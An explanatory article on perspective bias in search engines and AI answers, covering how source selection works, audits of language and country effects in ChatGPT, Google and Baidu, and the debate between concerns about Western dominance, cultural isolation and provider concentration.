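# Perspective bias and cultural diversity in search engines and AI answers

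## How search engines and AI assistants choose sources

Perspective bias is a systematic tendency of an information system to show the views or sources of some communities more than those of others. It matters most in search engines such as Google and Baidu and in AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because billions of people use them to look things up and each reply draws on a handful of the web's billions of pages. Researchers and critics disagree about how strong the bias is, which communities it disadvantages, and how much of it comes from the web itself.

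Language bias occurs when the language of a query determines which of the available views the searcher sees. For *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT from an internet connection in Oslo to recommend accounting software for freelancers. In Norwegian, all six runs named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta, and none named a global product. In English, on the same connection, all six named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and only one mentioned Fiken. Six runs per language is a small sample, and Żatuchin has a tie to Rankfor.AI, a vendor in this field, but the split is hard to attribute to chance.

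The two searchers got different lists because of a chain of automatic steps, and a source can drop out at any of them. Presumably nobody at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ever considered Norwegian accounting software. That is a reason to separate the fact of a bias from any verdict on it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) does this by using "bias" for a property of a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement. The difference between the lists isn't necessarily unfair, since a freelancer in Oslo may well be better off with the Norwegian one.

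### From the web to a ranked list

A search engine can only show pages that it has found. In its guide for website owners, Google describes three stages (crawling, indexing and serving) and warns that not every page gets through each one. In crawling, a program downloads pages, which it finds mostly by following links from pages it already knows. Site owners can forbid crawling, and the program can't reach pages behind a login. In indexing, Google analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks one to represent the group. It also records details such as the page's language and the country to which its content is local. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page. Pages lost at these early stages are easy to overlook, and no later step can restore them. Ekstrand and colleagues cite studies from the 2000s that found Chinese pages under-represented in search engines'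 indexes, before any ranking took place.

Ranking then orders the surviving pages to produce the ranked results, the familiar list of links. The oldest method it uses is term matching. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) explains that a page scores higher the more often it contains the words of the query, and that rare words count for more than common ones. A textbook version multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the page by log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. On its own, this method would limit most searchers to pages in their own language, because an English page about drought seldom contains the Swahili word *ukame*. Current engines also match by meaning, and Google tells site owners that it can recognise a relevant page without an exact match. Rankers also use other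 evidence, such as how many other pages link to a page (the idea behind Google's PageRank), its popularity, its age and the standing of its author.

Search engines treat language and location as separate ranking factors. *Problems with the use of Web search engines* (Lewandowski, 2008) described engines that ranked pages higher if they were in the language of the user's interface and, separately, if they came from the user's country. The German and English versions of Google returned the same pages in a different order. That was in 2007, and the details have surely changed, but national versions still differed visibly later. Gizmodo reported on Search Atlas, an academic tool that shows several of them side by side. A search for Tiananmen Square may lead with the 1989 massacre in one version and with directions for tourists in another.

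Users rarely see low-ranked results. Eye-tracking and click studies that Coghlan and colleagues review show that most attention goes to the top result and that few people look past the six or seven that fit on the first desktop screen. People also influence the ranking indirectly. Google's assessors grade sample results using a 168-page manual, and such grades help tune the ranking.

### From a ranked list to an AI answer

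An AI answer is a text that a language model writes in reply to a query, with or without cited sources. The model can write it from training alone, without looking anything up. The answer then reflects the mix of languages and countries in the text the model learned from. Żatuchin put six questions to a model through OpenAI's API, asking each one six times with web search on and six times with it off. The 36 answers written with search on contained 200 citations to 48 sites. The other 36 contained none, so readers cannot tell where the recommendations in them came from.

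In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and the model writes its answer from them. The AI Overview, the AI answer that Google places above its ranked results, works this way. Baidu has a similar feature, which some studies also call an AI Overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised language model that works with the ordinary ranking systems. According to Google's guide, a page can appear in an AI Overview only if it is indexed, is eligible for a text snippet in ordinary results, and belongs to a site included in the AI features. Pages that were missed in crawling or indexing therefore cannot appear. Google also acknowledges that when the vast majority of pages on a topic take one view, replies in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may reflect the imbalance.

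These systems often search for something other than what the user typed. Google's AI features send out several related queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. It may use the user's approximate location and saved memories to write these queries, so "good restaurants near me" might become "top restaurants San Francisco".

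In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed ChatGPT's search queries directly by recording the data its servers stream to the browser. They ran 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each with GPT-5.5 Instant. No run searched for the user's exact words. About 70% of runs for the Chinese questions searched only in English, so a Chinese page could appear only if it matched an English query. With the older GPT-5.2 Instant, tested on a smaller set of questions, 97% of runs for Chinese questions searched in both languages. In a larger analysis, the search analytics firm Peec AI found that nearly 78% of runs with a non-English prompt included at least one English background query, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*.

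Retrieval and citation further reduce the number of sources a reader sees. GPT-5.5 Instant fetched about 23 main candidate pages per run and cited between six and seven. This citation count includes supporting pages the reader may not see separately. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched more but did not cite many more sources. On a smaller, unmatched set of questions, it issued nearly 12 queries per run and fetched about 74 candidates, but cited fewer than eight.

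Language can also affect which of the fetched pages an assistant cites. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six openly available models an English question, a set of English documents and a sentence that one of the documents supported. The models had to give the number of that document. The researchers then replaced only the supporting document with a translation. The accuracy of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 85.9% to 76.0% when the document was in Spanish and to 67.3% when it was in Swahili. When the question was in another language, the models often did best with a supporting document in that language, so the preference is partly for English and partly for the language of the question. The models sometimes cited an irrelevant English page instead of a relevant page in another language. Ki and colleagues found no meaningful link between translation quality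 and the size of the effect. Their method needs access to a model's internals, so it is unknown whether the effect is as large in commercial assistants.

### Three meanings of "narrowing"

People who say that these systems narrow what the public sees can mean quite different things. They may mean that everyone sees the same sources, whatever their language or country, or that each community sees only its own, which is called parochialism. They may also mean that people see many different sources, but nearly all from a few countries.

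Google's results about capital cities are an example of that last condition. In *Digital hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) collected results for 188 capitals from local versions of Google. According to a summary by Graham, the results for "Accra" on Google's Ghanaian site came from six countries, five of them in the Global North, the world's richer countries. The United States had the opposite problem, because almost none of its results were written by outsiders.

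Two measures help distinguish these conditions. Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. Localness is the share of results or citations that come from the country the query is about or the country it is sent from. Suppose someone in Nairobi searches for the causes of drought, first in English and then in Swahili, and gets ten links each time. The lists share two links, both American.

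| Country of source | English query | Swahili query |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 | 2 |

The lists contain 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 different links, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/18, or about 0.11, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Localness is 10% for the English query and 20% for the Swahili one. Of the 18 links, 11 (7 + 6 − 2) are American, although the overlap alone would suggest that the two language communities see very different sources. If Kenyan pages replaced the eight Swahili results that the lists do not share, the overlap would stay at 0.11, but the localness of the Swahili list would rise from 20% to 80%.

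Overlap also depends on whether pages or publishers are counted. In the original example, if each link in a list has a different publisher and three more publishers appear in both lists with different pages, the overlap by publisher is 5/15, or 0.33. An encyclopedia, for instance, might appear in one list with its English article and in the other with its Swahili article. Definitions of localness vary too. Ballatore and colleagues asked whether content about a city came from that city's country. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, counted web addresses with the national ending of the country the query came from, a shortcut that misses local sites under ".com". Neither measure shows whether the pages disagree with one another. To measure the range of claims, researchers need other tools, such as the Hill-Shannon measure.

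### What an audit can show

The companies that run these systems publish outlines of how they work but keep the details secret. Outsiders therefore rely on audits, in which they send controlled queries to a system and record the results. The audit in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) is fairly typical. The auditors sent 500 randomly selected real Bing queries to both engines, in English and in Chinese translation, with the interface settings held fixed. They saved the results page, the text of any AI Overview and its visible sources. The audit has limitations. A translated Bing query may not be what a Chinese speaker would type, and Baidu produced an AI Overview for only 20 of the 500 English queries, too few to analyse by topic or source.

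An audit can show that a factor makes a difference by changing only that factor. Żatuchin kept a question in Turkish and changed only the connection, from Istanbul to Berlin. The answers stayed in Turkish, but German suppliers replaced most of the Turkish ones. Language had no measured effect in a second product category, project management software, so findings on one topic may not apply to others. Findings on one AI search service may not apply to others either, because Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that these services differ in how stable their sources are across languages.

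Audits need to repeat each query, because some of these systems give different results when asked the same question again. Żatuchin saw the top recommendation change on four of six prompts across six identical runs. Jiang and colleagues ran the same question twice in GPT-5.5 Instant and found a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 in the pages it retrieved (0.40 by website). If an audit of that model reported an overlap of 0.3 between English and Chinese versions of a question, it would have found no effect of language, since repeating the question in one language changes the pages about as much. But Zha and Chang repeated their health queries over a month and saw no meaningful variation.

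It is harder to establish why a system chooses its sources. When Lewandowski restricted Google to English pages from a German interface, more than half of the top results that he could assign to one language were still in German. He could only hypothesise that Google gave each page a probability of being in a language and boosted pages with some German in them. Zha and Chang likewise could not tell why the system cited few local health sources in smaller countries. There may be few prominent local sites to cite, or the system may favour international institutions, and their data fit both explanations. Żatuchin could not tell whether the switch from Fiken to FreshBooks happened in retrieval or in the model, because the ChatGPT web interface returned no citations.

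Auditors sometimes try to work around the secrecy by studying a stand-in, such as ordinary Google results or the programming interface OpenAI sells to developers. Jiang and colleagues compared both with GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Together, the two returned 26% of the pages and 49% of the websites that ChatGPT cited.

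## Western dominance or cultural isolation: two opposed concerns

In 2005 the president of France's national library warned that Google would teach future generations to see the world as Americans do. In 2023 three Harvard researchers complained that Google shows each language community mostly its own views. Both complaints are about perspective bias, but fixing the first problem can make the second worse.

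### Jeanneney's case against Google's book scanning

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan about 15 million books from five libraries: Harvard, Stanford, Michigan, Oxford and the New York Public Library. Jean-Noël Jeanneney, the historian who ran the Bibliothèque nationale de France, replied in *Le Monde* the following month and expanded his article into a short book that spring. He granted that free access to so many books looked like a "messianic dream" come true, but he feared for how later generations would see the world. Kessler (2005) translated his description of the danger as "a crushing domination, by America" in *Google digital library vs. France?*.

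Jeanneney argued that nobody can scan everything, so any scanning project involves drastic choices, in a passage reproduced by the French blog Outils Froids. *Jean-Noël Jeanneney's Critique of Google* (Bearman, 2006) reports his estimate that the Western world alone had printed about 100 million volumes, so 15 million would be a small part. He accepted that the partner libraries were open to foreign works, but he expected an "Anglo-Saxon" outlook to shape their choices. He had seen this effect in 1989, when he ran some of the celebrations for the bicentenary of the French Revolution and had to look for accounts of it in English and American databases. He wrote that the Scarlet Pimpernel, the fictional Englishman who rescues aristocrats from the guillotine, crushed *Quatre-vingt-treize*, Victor Hugo's novel of the Revolution, in those databases.

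Jeanneney also objected to Google's ranking, so scanning more foreign books would not have satisfied him. *Virtually brought to book* (2006), a Times Higher Education review of the English edition, summarises his argument that Google ranked results by existing popularity, which favours whatever is already strong. Even if Google scanned other languages in fair proportion, English texts would stay at the top and the rest would sit on pages that nobody has time to reach. His objection to popularity went beyond language, and he warned that "cultural populism" would favour "the most elementary, the least disturbing, and most commonplace products" (quoted in Jarnow, *google & the myth of universal knowledge*, 2007). He also expected the advertisements and preferred links beside the books to lead to sales, widening the gap between popular books and the rest.

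In May 2005 he searched the service for Hugo, Cervantes, Dante and Goethe and, according to Bearman, found only English translations. The publisher's summary, which the Institute for the Future of the Book quoted, mentions one exception, a Hugo in German. Google had barely begun scanning, as the Institute pointed out, so the test is weak evidence about the finished collection. But Bearman ran similar searches in October 2006, and the results were hardly better. "Miguel de Cervantes" brought up no Spanish text until the third screen. For "france revolution", which could be a French or an English query, the first book in French was the 239th result. When he typed *révolution* with its accent, more than 50 English books still came first. These searches don't show whether the cause was what Google had scanned or how it ranked the results, but in either case a reader who looked at only one screen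 would see English.

### The European answer

Jeanneney wanted Europe to compete with Google rather than stop it. He wanted a publicly funded rival with its own search engines, because he thought the quotas France had used to protect its cinema and television could not work on the web. Gallica, his library's digital collection, then offered 80,000 works, and he estimated its annual budget at less than a thousandth of what Google planned to spend.

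Politicians took up the idea quickly. President Jacques Chirac called a meeting with him in March, and Open Access News (2005), which covers the movement for free online research, approved, writing that "France is right to fight bits with bits". Salaün (2005) reports in *Bibliothèques numériques et Google-Print* that later that year nineteen national libraries signed a motion of support, six governments wrote to the presidents of the European Commission and the Council, and the Commission opened a consultation on digital libraries.

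This led to Europeana, a portal to the collections of European libraries, museums and archives that was meant to counter American dominance. It opened in November 2008 with about two million items. According to the European Commission's *EUROPEANA* (2008), France contributed 52% of them, the United Kingdom 10% and Germany 1%. Information Today's *Europeana.eu Launches* (2008) observed that visitors saw European events "primarily through French eyes", and gave the example of a French television documentary that represented the fall of the Berlin Wall. The search function also separated readers by language. It matched only the language the visitor typed, so "treaty" found only English material.

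### Replies to Jeanneney

Librarians soon checked the claim about selection. In *Anatomy of Aggregate Collections*, Lavoie, Connaway and Dempsey (2005) used WorldCat, the largest shared library catalogue, to count the books in Google's five partner libraries. The five held 10.5 million different books in more than 430 languages. Only 49% of these were in English, compared with perhaps 70% to 75% of a typical collection in an English-speaking country. The share was lower because large libraries tend to own the same English books but different books in other languages, so removing duplicates removed more English books than others. Of the English books, 13% were in at least four of the five libraries, but only 6% of the rest were.

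Discussing Dempsey's research, a French library blog concluded that the fear of an English-speaking ogre was largely a fantasy. Dempsey quoted this conclusion in *L'ogre anglophone* but cautioned that the figures describe what the libraries owned, and that Google and the libraries might choose to scan something else.

The figures for French almost support the opposite of Jeanneney's argument. French books made up 8% of the combined collection, or about 840,000, roughly ten times the number of works in Gallica. Most were probably still in copyright, so readers would have seen only extracts. Even so, Salaün had good reason to ask whether a worldwide library might help minority cultures, which had never had such a means of promotion. The figures are less encouraging for Arabic, which accounted for about 1% of the books. One reader of the Institute's site objected that "over 400 languages" sounds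 impressive until one sees how European the distribution is.

Google replied that the five libraries were a first step and that it would work with any library, according to BetaNews' *Google Book Effort Draws French Ire*. Google later signed up libraries in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and Japan. A student project at Stanford University suggests that Jeanneney's criticism may have been part of the reason.

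Other critics asked who should do the ranking if popularity did not. Jeanneney proposed a committee of experts, and the writer of an *Economist* article quoted in *more on french response to google* (Suber, 2005) could hardly believe that he was serious. The Stanford students held that people should decide for themselves what to read, rather than leave the choice to scholars. Salaün found it ironic that the head of a national library, whose job is to make everything accessible, wanted to select, while a private company collected without exclusion. Bearman doubted that a ranking acceptable to Jeanneney would be any less biased, although he thought that outsiders should be able to inspect and criticise the ranking method.

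These replies answer the charge about selection better than the one about ranking. An author whose book is result 239 gains little from a balanced collection, and readers don't fully decide what they read when they choose from whatever is ranked first. The Institute similarly thought the complaint about English was weak and the complaint about commercial pressure on rankings was strong.

### Digital hegemony

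Kessler, an American who welcomed both Google's project and a European competitor, thought that India, China, Vietnam or the Philippines could justifiably raise the same objection as Jeanneney. The geographers Ballatore, Graham and Sen later made this wider case in a study of searches for capital cities. They use the term "digital hegemony" for a situation in which producers in a few countries, in Graham's words, "get to define what is read by others". For 61 countries, American producers supplied more than half of the first page of results.

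Graham agrees that people need access to a range of outside sources, but objects that this range is slanted towards the Global North, as in the results for Accra. *Uneven Digital Geographies* describes the general problem, in which the North has tended to produce knowledge and the South to consume it. France, which Jeanneney presented as a victim, has a small sphere of influence of its own, mostly in results about African countries.

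Graham gives two reasons to care. First, search results affect the places they describe, because people use them to decide where to travel or spend money, and residents' understanding of a place depends partly on how others represent it. Second, low rankings perpetuate themselves. Pages from poorer countries have few links from other pages, so Google ranks them low and they attract few new links. Jeanneney makes the same argument about popularity, but these countries have far less chance than France of building a rival.

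The argument is weakest where it infers a page's viewpoint from its origin. A Ghanaian emigrant may have written an American page about Accra, and a page from Accra may copy a foreign guidebook. A localness score doesn't record either fact. Still, outsiders seem unlikely to describe a country just as its residents do, and the Scarlet Pimpernel is a fair example of the difference.

### The case against isolation

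Jeanneney told an interviewer that he did not want "everything reflected in an American mirror", according to The Life of Books' *French Call Europe to Arms Against "Americanization" of the Global Agenda* (2005). Luo, Puett and Smith (2023), in *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, use the same image for the opposite complaint. They argue that people think a search shows them other cultures, but "what they see is their own reflection".

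They compare language bias to a biased sample in statistics, because the results misrepresent the range of topics and views that the platform holds. An English image search for "wedding dress", for example, brings up mostly white Western gowns and few kimono-style or sari-like ones. In their account, the searcher uses a language only to ask a question, but Google treats it as a sign of the searcher's cultural position and filters the results accordingly.

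The title of Luo and colleagues' paper refers to the Hindu fable of six blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. The man at the tail thinks an elephant is like a rope, and the man at the leg thinks it is like a tree. Each describes his own part accurately but mistakes it for the whole animal, and in some versions the men accuse one another of lying and come to blows. Similarly, English speakers who look up Buddhism find meditation centres, while Vietnamese speakers find organisations that list ceremonies and offerings. These partial views would do little harm if people knew they were partial, but Luo and colleagues think that people tend to take the results for the whole.

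Luo and colleagues blame this partly on profit, because results that match a majority's view of its own culture satisfy users quickly and bring in more clicks on advertisements. This hurts people inside each community as well as outside it, since unpopular opinions and grassroots groups get little space beside powerful companies and agencies. They call this a "tyranny of the majority".

Luo and colleagues argue that English speakers are as confined as anyone else, even though so much of the web is in English. An English query leads to an Anglo-American view of a subject, and its readers may dismiss other perspectives as irrelevant or wrong without examining them. The researchers are especially worried about Americans who want to understand modern China. If they search in English, they will read about China's rise in terms of what Americans value and miss things that matter to people in China.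 Distance doesn't explain the differences between results, because the researchers set the location of all their Google searches to the United States, to imitate people there who speak different languages. Two neighbours could therefore get quite different accounts of the same subject.

The same team found that the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old, gave an Anglo-American view whatever the language of the question. This is Western dominance for a Vietnamese speaker, but it also isolates English speakers, who see only the view they already know.

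Two parts of the argument need more support than Luo and colleagues give them. They compared search results but did not test what readers believed afterwards, so their claim that each group mistakes its view for the whole is a plausible assumption. They also judge results against the full range of views available, but say that this range is hard to measure and do not try. If Google sampled the web in proportion to the number of pages, English pages would crowd out most others, and Jeanneney's complaint would apply again. If it gave every culture equal room, someone would have to decide which cultures count and who speaks for them, a role similar to that of the committee of experts that *The Economist* mocked. Luo and colleagues ask whether a search tool should try to show the full range of views, but say only that experts from many fields should work on the question.

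### Where the two concerns conflict

The bicentenary shows the conflict. Jeanneney wanted French people who looked up their Revolution to find French accounts of it. By the standard of Luo and colleagues, a French searcher who finds only French accounts sees only their own culture's view, and the Scarlet Pimpernel, however unfair to the Jacobins, at least offers an outside one. Graham raises both concerns in one study, objecting that Ghana's results contain too little from Ghana and that American results lack outside views.

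His position is consistent, but only because the two countries have different starting points. Suppose Google replaced five American pages about Ghana's economy with five pages from Accra. This would reduce Western dominance for readers in both countries. It would also reduce isolation for American readers, but increase it for Ghanaian readers, who would see fewer outside views. So the two concerns conflict mainly over what people in less visible countries read about themselves, and hardly over what Americans read about other countries.

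Unfortunately, the change that causes the conflict is also the easier one to make. A search engine that already favours the searcher's language and country can show Ghanaians more Ghanaian pages by slightly strengthening that preference, but it would have to weaken the preference to show those pages to Americans.

More local sources may also fail to give a community much of a voice. If the most visible local pages belong to large companies or state agencies, as Luo and colleagues fear, a searcher in Accra or Hanoi gets the view of a domestic establishment instead of a foreign one. Jeanneney would perhaps consider that progress, but Luo and colleagues would not.

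The two concerns reflect a disagreement about what people most need from a search. Jeanneney cared about a nation's "understanding of itself" and its image abroad, so he wanted the nation's own account to be easy to find. Luo and colleagues care most about whether people understand other groups. The first screen shows only half a dozen results, so a search engine often can't serve both aims well.

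### What each concern predicts

Neither side wrote its case as a set of predictions, but each implies a pattern that an audit could look for.

| What the audit measures | Dominance predicts | Isolation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for non-English queries | Mostly from the United States and a few other rich countries | Mostly from places where people speak the language |
| Localness by country | High in the United States, low in poorer countries | High nearly everywhere |
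| Overlap between languages | High, at least by publisher | Low |
| Views in the results | Anglo-American views in every language | Each community's own majority view |

The two concerns differ most clearly in whether they predict the same effect for every language. If Luo and colleagues are right, English and Vietnamese speakers should be about equally isolated. If Jeanneney and the geographers are right, English-language sources should appear in everyone's results, while sources in other languages should seldom appear in the results of English searches.

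An audit can easily find both patterns in the same data. Suppose that someone in Dakar searches in French for information about Senegal and gets pages mostly from Paris. An auditor who sorts the pages by language will find that French speakers see only French-language sources, which looks like isolation. If the auditor sorts them by country instead, they will show that people in Senegal learn about their own country mostly from France, which is dominance. The same applies to Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and English, which are also spoken in both rich and poor countries.

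Low overlap in the links returned for different languages is weaker evidence of isolation than it looks, because different pages can have much the same content. Luo and colleagues found that results for technical terms such as "Jacobian matrix" differed little in content across languages. An auditor who counted only shared links could wrongly conclude that Thai and German students who looked up such a term had found different information, even if both had read the same definition.

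## Concern about a few powerful providers, and the sceptics' reply

Jeanneney objected to Google's American outlook, and Luo and colleagues objected to the way it sorts people by language. A third group of critics objects that a handful of providers control what most people read, which would be true even if Google got the mix of sources exactly right. Sceptics answer that somebody has to sort the web, that every way of sorting it favours something, and that the critics have no neutral ranking to offer.

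### Introna and Nissenbaum on commercial search

People have worried about concentration in search since soon after Google was founded. In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued that search engines systematically give prominence to some kinds of site and leave others out, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that this conflicted with the ideals that had won the Web its support. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* cited an estimate of 800 million web pages, of which no leading engine at the time indexed more than a small fraction.

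Much of the exclusion could have happened without bad intent. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) points to the engines' heavy reliance on links, which put minority voices at the same disadvantage that Graham describes for poorer countries.

Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would correct this. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010), a review of their argument ten years on, says they did not think searchers would have enough real choice among engines, and they expected a market to pander to mass tastes. People who never notice a missing page also have no reason to switch engines. Introna and Nissenbaum wanted public oversight and full disclosure of how engines rank pages, since searchers can't allow for a bias they don't know about.

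Neither remedy was in place by 2010. Granka, who was at both Google and Stanford, thought full disclosure would do more harm than good. Spammers would exploit the published formulas, and if engines copied one another's formulas, they would all return the same sites. She also thought search was partly democratic, because searchers vote with their clicks. If the third result gets more clicks than the two above it, an engine may move it up.

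The comparison with voting is only partly convincing. People can click only on what an engine shows them, and most look only at the top results. Engines also averaged clicks across everyone who had typed the same query. If they did so without regard to country, Americans would outvote Ghanaians on every English query that both groups typed. The results would then reflect something close to the mass taste that Introna and Nissenbaum had in mind.

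### How AI could add to providers' power

Searchers who get a list of links judge the documents for themselves, but when a language model summarises the documents, the provider's system does much of that judging. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, doubt that many people will click through to check. The sites also lose readers, and therefore subscriptions and advertising revenue, even though the answers depend on what those sites publish.

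Few organisations can build such a system, because training a large model takes computing power and data that only a handful of institutions own, most of them private companies. Mitra and colleagues call this a "compute and data moat". Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and adapt the models. This makes auditing easier, but Mitra and colleagues think it does little to reduce the companies' control, because outsiders can then only adjust and criticise what the companies have designed. They suggest public computing infrastructure, though they admit it would guarantee nothing.

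AI may also make providers better at changing people's minds. Research that Mitra and colleagues cite found that people are more likely to read opposing views when they are written in language like their own side's. A provider that knows a user's habits and politics could use a model that writes in any style to steer what that user buys or believes. Companies that depend on advertising have an obvious motive to do this. But Mitra and colleagues describe a risk and don't show that any provider uses AI to promote a point of view, and they call their account incomplete and speculative.

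Another concern is whose values a model follows. Developers commonly align models with "human values" through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This has reduced some types of harmful output, and Mitra and colleagues don't want companies to stop moderating. But they object that the developer alone decides what counts as desirable, when people disagree about whether any values are universal. An answer about marriage or blasphemy that raters in one country find balanced may seem partisan to readers in another.

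Mitra and colleagues expect the harms to fall on people who already have little power. Writers and artists supply training material without payment, and poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, label data for products whose profits go elsewhere. Others may then mistake the way some of these workers' communities write for a machine's. Models also reproduce stereotypes from their training data and may treat a language as if it had no dialects, so people can get answers in their own language that still leave out people like them.

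### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose a provider read Graham's study of capital cities and then gave Ghanaian sources half of the first page for every query about Ghana. The results would improve, but nobody in Ghana would have had a say in the decision, and the next chief executive could reverse it. A government could also put pressure on the company. Mitra and colleagues stress this danger, because even owners who answer to civil society hold a kind of control that an autocratic state could abuse. They add that companies may lack the knowledge to make such choices well.

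Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, extends the criticism to research on fair rankings. Some researchers have treated the exposure that search results give to each end of the political spectrum as a question of fairness. Mitra objects that this assumes both ends have equal merit. He also thinks that asking the owners of search engines to adjust the balance makes their enormous influence over public debate seem acceptable. Mitra made this objection from inside the industry, while at Microsoft Research, whose parent company runs the search engine Bing.

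### The sceptical case

Some sceptics accept that search engines are biased. In InformIT's *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), Eric Goldman, an American law professor, rejects the belief that search engines are objective because machines run them. He points out that people choose which pages to index, which factors to rank them by and how much each factor counts. Companies also intervene by hand. In November 2005 he saw Google attach a notice calling its results for "Jew" offensive. But he concludes that bias is "both necessary and desirable", because search engines, like other media companies, have to choose content that satisfies their audience. He expected personalised results to ease many of the remaining worries, since no single site would then come first for everyone.

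James Grimmelmann, also a law professor, used similar reasoning against "search neutrality", a principle that supporters wanted to turn into a legal duty of even-handedness. The founders of Foundem, a British price-comparison site, began campaigning for it after Google dropped the site from the top three results to the 70s in June 2006, while Yahoo and Microsoft went on ranking it highly. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann (2010) examined eight meanings advocates had given the term and rejected them all. He gives three examples in a summary on his blog, The Laboratorium (2011). Equal treatment of all sites makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell sites apart. Relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce. A rule that engines may return only "good" results would dictate what people may see.

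Grimmelmann was equally unmoved by Foundem's high rank on other search engines, which he thought showed only that Yahoo and Google had different opinions. He also anticipated the demand that Google show people views unlike their own. *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”* (Goldman, 2011) quotes his reply that this isn't neutrality, because it assumes that some results are objectively correct. The same objection applies to Luo and colleagues, who judge results against the full range of available views.

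Grimmelmann himself judges a search engine by whether it gives users what they want. In *What to Do About Google?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he compares it to a hotel concierge, who would be wrong to recommend the best French restaurant in town to a guest who wants a grilled cheese sandwich. In *Speech Engines*, he complains that the leading legal theories of search treat users as a passive audience. His argument extends easily to language, since most people want pages they can read and products they can use.

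Phillips-Brown makes the most careful argument that no neutral ranking exists. Suppose an engine tries to rank pages only by relevance. For the query "hurricane", one page explains in detail how hurricanes form and tells the history of an obscure storm. Another explains their formation briefly but covers Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative and the second covers a more popular topic, and the idea of relevance doesn't settle how much each quality should count. The searcher's purpose sometimes does, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that favours either page, so the engine has to order them by some other value.

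Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide what to choose among. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. Similarly, suppose 90 English pages and 10 Swahili pages answer a question equally well. A search engine that draws a page at random will pick an English one nine times in ten. If it draws a language first, the two languages are equally likely, but each Swahili page is nine times as likely to appear as each English page (1 in 20 against 1 in 180).

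The 90 English pages show that an imbalance can begin before a search engine ranks anything. In a passage quoted by The Technium, Grimmelmann wrote that an engine with no values of its own would "merely replicate the underlying biases of the web itself". He meant commerce and spam, but the point also applies to language. If hardly anyone has published on a subject in Swahili, no ranking can fill a results page with good Swahili sources.

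AI has added an argument that was hardly available when Goldman and Grimmelmann wrote. A model can draw on a page in English or Chinese and answer in Swahili, which helps someone who reads only Swahili and would once have had little use for that page. People with the least material in their own language may therefore have the most to gain.

### Testing the two cases against each other

Phillips-Brown goes on to show that complaints about bias still make sense even though no ranking is neutral. Sometimes a company's other values override relevance, so that a less relevant page ranks above a more relevant one, which is avoidable. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for doing this to rival shopping services, including Foundem. In other cases values complement relevance by settling the order of pages when relevance alone cannot, as with the two hurricane pages. Some value has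 to settle it, but people can still object to the company's choice, for example if it chose the weighting that needed the least computation.

Grimmelmann accepts part of this concern. In his Communications of the ACM column, he argues that Google deceives its users if it demotes pages it knows they prefer. He thought US regulators were right to look for deception before they dropped their inquiry into Google in January 2013. But a rule against deception would catch little perspective bias. An American and a Ghanaian account of the same drought may be equally relevant, so a company could favour American accounts for decades without demoting a page it knew to be better.

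The sceptics are less persuasive about providers' size. *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?* argues that Google's large share of searches doesn't cause bias, because its rivals make editorial choices too. That is a good reason to doubt that breaking up Google would end bias, but it doesn't make size harmless. A magazine's slant does limited damage when readers have other magazines, but in 2013, by Grimmelmann's own account, Google received more than 90% of searches in many European countries. Granka's point that secret formulas keep engines different has the same weakness, because those differences help the public only if people use different engines.

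Those who worry about concentration give good reasons to think that a few companies could bias what people see, but they have not shown that having more companies would reduce that bias. Ten competing engines that index the same web and rely on the same clicks might all send a reader in Accra to the same American pages. On oversight, Mitra and colleagues want democratic control over providers but fear what autocratic governments would do with such control, and Grimmelmann expected the industry to capture any regulator of search neutrality.

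Sceptics can't rely too heavily on the state of the web to explain bias either. If an engine has to add its own judgements to keep out spam, as Grimmelmann says, its owner can't claim that the results merely reflect what people publish. And if Introna and Nissenbaum were right about links, ranking enlarges the web's existing imbalance.

Goldman placed hope in personalisation. Fitting results to a person's language and country does stop one site from coming first everywhere, but it is also what Luo and colleagues criticise. AI answers also weaken the argument that users can choose for themselves. Goldman and Grimmelmann wrote about lists, where a dissatisfied reader could try the next link. An AI answer offers fewer alternatives, and Mitra and colleagues expect it to discourage the clicks that Granka likened to votes.

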